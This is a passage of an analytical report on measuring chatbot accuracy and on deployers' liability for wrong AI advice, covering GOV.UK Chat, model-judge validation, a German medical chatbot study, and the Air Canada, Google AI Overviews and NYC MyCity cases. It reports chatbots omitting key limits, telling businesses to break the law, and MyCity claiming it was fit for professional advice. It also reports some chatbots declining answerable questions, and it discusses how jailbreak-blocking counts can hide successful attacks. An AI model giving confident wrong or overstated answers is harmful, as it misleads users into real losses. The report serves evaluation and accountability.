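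Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, which GDS credits to its data scientists and better underlying models. Its assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, so a correct but incomplete answer can still fail. This is stricter than the Stanford legal study, which counted a correct answer to part of a question as accurate. The remaining 10% therefore includes both harmless gaps and omissions that could cost a user thousands of pounds.

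The table shows GDS's main results, each with the range that sampling error alone could explain. The sample sizes for accuracy and answer rate assume that both figures come from the 1,338 in-scope questions that GDS reviewed in its app pilot. The usefulness and satisfaction figures apparently come from 45 survey responses.

| Result | Published figure | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 90% | 88–92% |
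| In-scope questions answered | 88% | 86–90% |
| Users who found it useful | 73% | 59–84% |
| Users who were satisfied | 64% | 50–77% |
| Misuse attempts blocked | 508 of 508 | Up to 0.6% could succeed |

The 508 attempts were jailbreaks by users in the two pilots. The result is good, but the 0.6% bound applies only to similar attempts, and a determined attacker would try harder. The result also depends on how GDS identified the attempts. If it counted only those that its guardrails detected, it would have missed any successful ones, and the product would have scored 100% regardless of how many succeeded. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats that the product blocked every attempt in the October 2025 pilot, and mentions testing by the government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, but does not explain how the attempts were counted.

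A 10% rate of inaccuracy produces many inaccurate answers when a chatbot is widely used. More than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions between the soft launch in March 2026 and the official launch in May, and National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* reports that accuracy matched the earlier tests. If the chatbot answered 88% of those questions, about 1,300 answers were inaccurate. The government hopes for much heavier use. Horton's *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports internal research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of routine enquiries, and some call centres take around 100,000 calls a day. If the chatbot received 50,000 questions a day and performed as it did in the tests, it would give about 4,400 inaccurate answers daily. Some of those callers would have received wrong advice from a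 person too, so the figure does not measure additional harm.

### The missing childcare threshold

The most prominent criticism came from the tax expert Dan Neidle, who told The Times in May 2026, as the chatbot launched, that some of its answers on tax were misleading. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* describes the main example. A user earning £99,000 asked how a £1,000 rise would affect their eligibility for tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

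The scheme does have a limit, and a person loses eligibility when their expected adjusted net income exceeds £100,000. Adjusted net income is a tax measure that can include other income, such as savings interest. If this user's adjusted net income were just their salary, the rise would take them to exactly £100,000 and they would still qualify, so the chatbot's conclusion may have been right. But one more pound of income would end their eligibility, and the answer gave them no reason to check. DSIT disputes the criticism and told National Technology News that the chatbot had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions.

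A grader who looks only at the conclusion might pass this answer. It should probably fail GDS's completeness criterion, since a user near the limit needs to know that the limit exists. The definition has to come before the grading because otherwise a deployer can decide after a complaint that an omission was acceptable.

Two independent tests found similar gaps. For one of them, described in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) put common tax questions to the chatbot in May. It handled a question about £5,000 of bank interest well. Asked about giving a house to a sister, it replied that no capital gains tax would arise, although the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, which can produce a tax bill. Asked whether a user with a £33,000 pension had to repay the winter fuel payment, it began with "No", but later suggested checking whether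 the user had other income. The £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income. LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90% on tax, though from a much smaller sample.

The consumer organisation Which? found that an answer about a landlord's tax was technically correct but left out the choice between a £1,000 allowance and actual expenses. It also failed to mention that landlords cannot simply deduct mortgage interest. Neither test gives a reliable error rate, because the testers chose a few questions and published the instructive ones. The results suggest that GDS should publish accuracy by topic, starting with tax, one of the subjects users ask about most.

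Ian Murray, then minister for digital government and data, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". To support that claim, someone would have to put the same real questions to the chatbot and to helpline staff, and have specialists grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which. The staff would need to be free to ask callers questions and refer difficult cases, as they normally do. Public Sector Network objects to the minister's comparison for much the same reason.

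### Checking a model judge

Experts can't read tens of thousands of answers, so most large evaluations use a model as the judge. To check the judge, an evaluator has experts grade a random sample of answers and compares their grades with the judge's. The percentage of matching grades is a poor summary. If 95% of the answers are good, a judge that passes everything matches the experts' grades 95% of the time but never finds an error. The evaluator needs to know the judge's sensitivity (the share of faulty answers it flags) and specificity (the share of good answers it passes). This requires enough faulty answers in the sample, so the evaluator may have to add some.

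These two numbers also allow a correction. If the judge flags a share a of the answers and has sensitivity S and specificity C, the estimated true error rate is

(a + C − 1) / (S + C − 1).

If 10% of a product's answers are wrong, a strict judge with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 71%, like the one from the groundedness tests described earlier, would flag 34% of its answers. A lenient judge with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98% would flag 6.8%. The formula recovers the true rate of 10% in both cases, provided that S and C come from answers similar to the ones under test. A vendor that quotes the lenient judge's raw result understates its product's error rate by about a third.

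The Dell engineers who tested retrieval fusion also built an LLM judge for their company's technical support. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026) gave the judge the title and description of the customer's case, the conversation so far and the retrieved text, so it could detect answers that addressed the wrong fault or repeated a step the customer had already tried. It scored answers on eight measures, including whether they kept commands and error codes intact and whether the steps were likely to resolve the case.

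Chhabra and colleagues used the judge to compare two models, Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss, on 469 turns from real support cases. On longer questions, a common general-purpose measure of faithfulness to the sources put Llama well ahead, at 0.81 against 0.60, while the judge's own measure of grounding put gpt-oss slightly ahead, at 0.76 against 0.71. They conclude that general measures can mislead a deployer. That is plausible, but the comparison alone can't show which measure ranked the models correctly on grounding.

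The evidence for the judge is a comparison with two human experts on 60 turns. The judge agreed with them on 88% of turns about hallucination, 91% about keeping commands and codes intact, and 84% about resolving the case. Two experts can produce a majority grade only when they agree, so these figures may leave out the turns that people found hardest to grade. The 91% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because almost all the answers scored well on commands and codes, and a judge that approved every answer might have agreed with the experts about as often.

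A second judge, based on Llama, also preferred gpt-oss overall, which is reassuring because it did not favour its own model. But on short questions, which averaged three or four words, the first judge found no significant difference between the models, while the second found a clear one. When two products differ by a small margin, a deployer should try a second judge before choosing between them.

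The framework also combines the eight measures into a weighted average and sorts the results into four severity bands, from critical to minor. Grounding has a weight of 0.20, so an answer that scored zero for grounding and full marks for everything else would receive 0.80, close to gpt-oss's average of 0.81 on long questions. An error's severity should instead depend on how much it could harm the customer. The average is still useful for spotting a decline after an update, and the judge costs about 1.4 cents a turn, which is cheap enough to run it after every change.

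### A test with patients in Germany

Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues followed several of the six steps with real patients in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (2026). They built ten chatbots for rheumatic diseases, each using OpenAI's GPT-4o and the current German guideline for one disease. Rheumatologists at 13 centres gave out leaflets and posters with access codes, and patient groups publicised the chatbots. Between September 2025 and January 2026, users asked 6,291 questions in 1,534 sessions. They asked mostly about their disease and medication, for example, how soon a drug would start to work.

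Two rheumatologists independently graded 100 randomly chosen answers. The team used the rheumatologists' grades to improve the instructions for a model judge, which then graded all 6,291 answers.

| The judge's grades | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 79.1% | 14.9% | 6.0% |
| Safety | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Support from the retrieved guideline | 45.0% | 44.2% | 10.9% |

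A vendor could describe these results as 0.2% unsafe, 6.0% incorrect or 20.9% less than fully correct. The first two figures are hard to reconcile, because the judge gave about 377 answers the worst correctness grade, for "major errors with potential for harm", but classified only 11 as potentially unsafe. Both rheumatologists reviewed those 11 and agreed that one was potentially unsafe, a statement that patients could receive cortisone injections under the skin during a flare.

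The chatbots may have given more than one unsafe answer. The doctors reviewed the judge's 11 alarms, but of the answers it had passed, they graded the safety of only the 100 in the sample. Even if all 100 had been safe, the upper bound on the share of unsafe answers would be 3%, or nearly 190 of the 6,291. Wilhelmi and colleagues acknowledge that a random sample provides little information about rare dangerous failures, and recommend a separate test that includes more of them.

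The judge agreed with the two doctors most closely on safety. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its agreement with them was 0.91 and 0.96 for safety, and 0.82 and 0.74 for correctness. Agreement was 0.38 on whether the guideline supported the answer, which just one doctor graded, and below 0.2 on the difficulty of the question. The judge rated 21.9% of all the answers fully ready for patients, while the doctors gave that rating to 93% and 86% of their sample. The team apparently measured agreement on the same 100 answers it had used to improve the judge, so the judge may do worse on new ones.

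Some errors came from the guidelines. One chatbot told users that no JAK inhibitor drugs were approved for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, because its guideline was out of date. In other cases, the chatbots gave sound answers from GPT-4o's training, despite an instruction to use only the guideline. The chatbots declined 263 questions, but a rheumatologist found that they could have answered 45 of them from the guidelines.

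The study is unusually informative because it used questions from ordinary use and had specialists check at least some of the grading. It did not follow patients afterwards, so the harm from the 377 or so incorrect answers is unknown. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably do better on correctness, though not on outdated guidelines.

### Ratings, resolution rates and scripted questions

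Users in the German study could mark each answer "like" or "dislike". They rated 2,671 answers and liked 92.9% of them, while the judge found only 79.1% of answers fully correct. Of the 190 dislikes, 125 were mainly for too little detail, which leaves at most 65 for all other reasons, including inaccuracy. If incorrect answers were as common among the rated answers as overall, users rated about 160 incorrect answers and disliked fewer than half of them for anything other than a lack of detail. One user did write that two JAK inhibitors were in fact approved for ankylosing spondylitis, but most patients can't be expected to know this.

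GOV.UK Chat's user ratings are also a poor guide to accuracy. Nearly 70% of users found the prototype useful in 2023, compared with 73% in the latest survey, while the accuracy score from the Government Digital Service (GDS) has risen by 14 points since the first benchmark. The users and the questions were different, so the comparison is rough. Ratings can reflect trust in the organisation more than the quality of the answer. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) reports that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because the product carried the GOV.UK name.

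A resolution rate measures the share of conversations that end without further contact. It includes people who give up, and wrong answers can also raise it. A user told that no capital gains tax is due on a gift has no reason to ask again, while a user told that the tax depends on the property's value may ask more questions or call a helpline. If the first answer was wrong and a tax bill arrives a year later, the conversation has already been counted as resolved.

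The Dell tests offer some evidence that a model can be more useful but less accurate. On short questions, the first judge scored gpt-oss higher than Llama for helpfulness (0.69 against 0.61) and for steps likely to resolve the case (0.70 against 0.65), but lower for grounding (0.69 against 0.74). A company that chose a model by resolution rate might well have picked gpt-oss, which made more unsupported statements. Resolution rates and ratings are useful for running a service, and a sudden rise in dislikes is a good reason to read the logs. But a company that grades only disliked answers will miss most of the errors that users did not recognise.

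Scripted questions have the opposite weakness, because their writers know the right answers but have to guess how people will ask. The Medicaid study showed how far results on scripted and real messages can differ. Adding more scripted questions does not solve this by itself. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, asked general-purpose models more than 22,000 artificial questions and compared their answers with information from GOV.UK. The models were mostly accurate but had a "long tail" of serious mistakes. One model, Qwen3-32B, said that a pregnant woman could claim a maternity grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. It also gave a tax deadline for a small charity without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines the deadline.

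The set has 22,000 questions, so chance has little effect on an average score, and it is well suited to comparing models or checking an update. It does not measure how often real users leave out the country they live in or the legal form of their charity. The results also do not measure how GOV.UK Chat performs, because the Open Data Institute tested general models without that product's search and guardrails. Scripted questions are the best way to test situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a child's overdose, as long as the tester reports those results separately from the error rate on real questions.

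## Answering for wrong advice

Even a well-tested product will misinform some people, and at first they bear the loss. The deployer bears it only if those people discover the mistake, can prove what the product displayed and pursue a claim. A Canadian ruling concerned a customer who relied on a wrong answer, and a German one concerned two companies that an AI summary described as dishonest.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

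Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline does not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for the discount within a week.

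The airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that reasonable reliance on it caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable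 submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The decision came 15 months after the conversation with the chatbot.

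The ruling does not bind other courts, though it may persuade them. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) think South African courts may well reason the same way, but they knew of no reported case there about a chatbot.

The decision also leaves several questions open. Liability depended on a lack of reasonable care, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A deployer with good test records could at least argue that it had been careful. The airline relied on contract terms it never produced, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted term could have protected it. The duty of care came from the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer, and the user of a free government or charity service may not have such a relationship with the provider.

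### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. LG München I (2026), a judgment of a regional court in Munich, concerns two related publishing companies. When someone typed the name of their online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam", and the overview for that search began with "yes". It associated the publishers with companies they had no connection to, and included claims that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions and often changed names. One of its sources, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

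On 28 May 2026 the court issued an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating most of these statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awarded no damages. German law normally requires a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation on a page it lists. The court denied Google this protection because it considered the overview Google's own content. The overview organised and evaluated the results in its own words and, above all, made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.

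Google argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users knew they had to check AI output. The court accepted that users could check, but held that this does not excuse the publisher of a false statement. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without reading the article inside. The overview was complete in itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

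The court also found that Google could have compared the overview with the linked pages, which is essentially what a groundedness check does. Google did not do this even after the publishers complained by email and through its online form on 2 February. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overview later changed, and a newer version warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because the software might produce the old statements again and Google had given no binding promise to prevent this.

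Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling*, reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal and described the errors as "specific and narrow". No outcome appears to have been reported since. The ruling protects companies from false statements about them but does not decide whether a user who follows bad advice can recover the loss. This kind of injunction doesn't require proof of fault, whereas Moffatt had to show negligence.

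Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided a trademark case the other way. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI-written search texts about imitations of its perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court did not treat the texts as Google's own use of the trademarks, because they stayed close to the ordinary search results and every statement linked to a matching result. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the two courts' views as markedly different, while SKW Schwarz thinks they can be reconciled. The facts support SKW Schwarz's view, since only the Munich overview made claims that its sources did not contain. But trademark law applies a different test from the law on reputation, so the Berlin ruling does not mean that an accurate summary always avoids liability.

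### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. The Mayor's Office promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023). In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY found that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. It said employers could take a share of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

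The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the page now told users to double-check answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. Shortly before the errors became public, the commissioner for small business had said at a panel, "That can't happen to government," referring to the Air Canada case.

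The city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. But in September 2024 a council member complained that it was still giving inaccurate information about permits and starting a business. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building the chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000 and that the city had taken it down by 4 February. Reporters and readers found most of the published errors by testing the chatbot, so it is unclear how many business owners acted on wrong advice.

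The public record gives only a partial picture of how the three products worked.

| Product | Retrieval | Guardrails | Handoff to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; customers could phone staff separately |
| Google's AI Overviews | Present | Unknown; Google did not show the court that it had checked the statements | None described in the judgment |
| MyCity | Probably present, but not confirmed | Present, according to the city; details unknown | Unknown |

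Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model, since Moffatt's conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An official told the city council that the MyCity chatbot drew on a fixed set of data, but the official could not say what was in it, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024). The city described "safeguards and controls" on the chatbot's responses (in the summary of citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024)). These incidents therefore show that a deployer can be held responsible whatever technology produced the answer, but they can't show that retrieval or guardrails in general failed.

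### Disclaimers and source links

There are reasonable arguments for warnings and links. Users learn something true about the product from a warning, and careful users can follow a link to find the rule. The Munich court mentioned that the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have helped Google on that point. In Berlin, links to matching results helped Google win. Grünecker also argues that making providers liable for every generated statement could lead them to block too much.

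Neither links nor warnings worked well in these cases. Air Canada lost even though its link led to the correct rule. Google's links led to pages that did not support the overview, so they were evidence against it. MyCity warned people not to rely on a service meant to give them reliable information. A deployer that advertises quick, trustworthy answers will probably struggle to argue that users should not have trusted them.

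Neither ruling covered a term like GOV.UK Chat's, which makes users responsible for checking its answers. Such a term might protect a deployer in some countries, particularly if the service is free, but it leaves any loss with the user, who is least able to recognise the error. Deployers should include links to help users, but should not rely on links or a general warning as a legal defence. A specific statement next to the answer, such as "This applies only to private tenants", is more useful because users then know what to check.

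Legal exposure is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose a wrong answer costs a user £200, but only one misinformed user in 20 recovers the money from the deployer. The deployer pays an average of £10 per wrong answer. Suppose also that each handoff costs £8 and staff err 3% of the time. If the deployer used its own £10 loss in the earlier rule for deferral, the system would hand off only when its chance of being wrong was above 83% (8/10 + 0.03). With the user's full £200 loss, the threshold falls to 7% (8/200 + 0.03). A deployer should base the rule on what the error costs the user, even if it expects few claims.

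Neither ruling decides whether a deployer can recover its losses from the company that supplied its model. That depends largely on their contract, so the deployer should settle the terms before launch.

### What to do after an error

When someone reports a serious error, the deployer should stop the product from answering questions on that topic, or send them to staff, while it investigates. The deployer also needs a working complaints route. The publishers emailed their complaint to an address that could not process it, and Google referred them to a form.

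Before anyone changes the system, staff should save the conversation, its search log, the model version and the result of every check, because a deployer without its own record may have to accept the user's. They should also keep any screenshot from the user. Moffatt's screenshot showed what the chatbot had written, and the Munich publishers relied on emailed copies and a printout because Google would not confirm that the overviews had appeared.

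If an airline's product did use retrieval and gave the answer Moffatt received, staff could use the log to find which part failed and therefore what to repair.

| What the log shows | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An old page that allowed claims after travel | The document | Remove the page or mark when its rule ended |
| No current page among the retrieved chunks | The knowledge base, splitting or search | Add the page if it is missing, or fix the chunks or ranking |
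| The current page, contradicted by the answer | The writing, and any groundedness check that passed it | Change the instructions or model, and retest the check |
| A failed check, but the answer went out anyway | The software that acts on the check | Make a failed check block or defer the answer |

If the document is at fault, its owner should correct or remove both the original and the copy in the knowledge base. The deployer then has to rebuild the index and delete any stored answers based on the old text. One correct answer afterwards is not enough to show that the problem is fixed, because the output can vary, as the Munich court recognised. If staff run the question 300 times in realistic wordings and find no error, the rule of three lets them be about 95% confident that the error rate for similar questions is below 1%.

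Other users may have received the same wrong answer to a differently worded question, so staff should search the logs for answers that used the faulty document chunk or made the same claim, and read the matches. They should first contact people who can still avoid a loss, such as customers who have booked but not yet travelled. The message should give the wrong statement, the correct one, any deadline and the name of someone with authority to put things right. An Air Canada employee acknowledged the error and noted it for a future update, but Moffatt still had to bring a claim to get the money.

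A deployer can't contact the people who received wrong advice if it can't identify them. The MyCity chatbot recorded people's questions but no identifying information, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). That protected their privacy, but the city could not use those records to warn a business owner who had received illegal advice about tips. A product without accounts could let users leave an email address for corrections, and should post notices of serious errors where returning users will see them.

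**The case should go into the test set.** The test should include the user's original wording, several rephrasings and similar questions with a different correct answer. For the airline, one such question would come from a customer who has not yet travelled and can still get the discount. Without that question, a repair that made the product refuse every bereavement fare would pass. The results for these cases, like those for scripted questions, should stay separate from the overall error rate.
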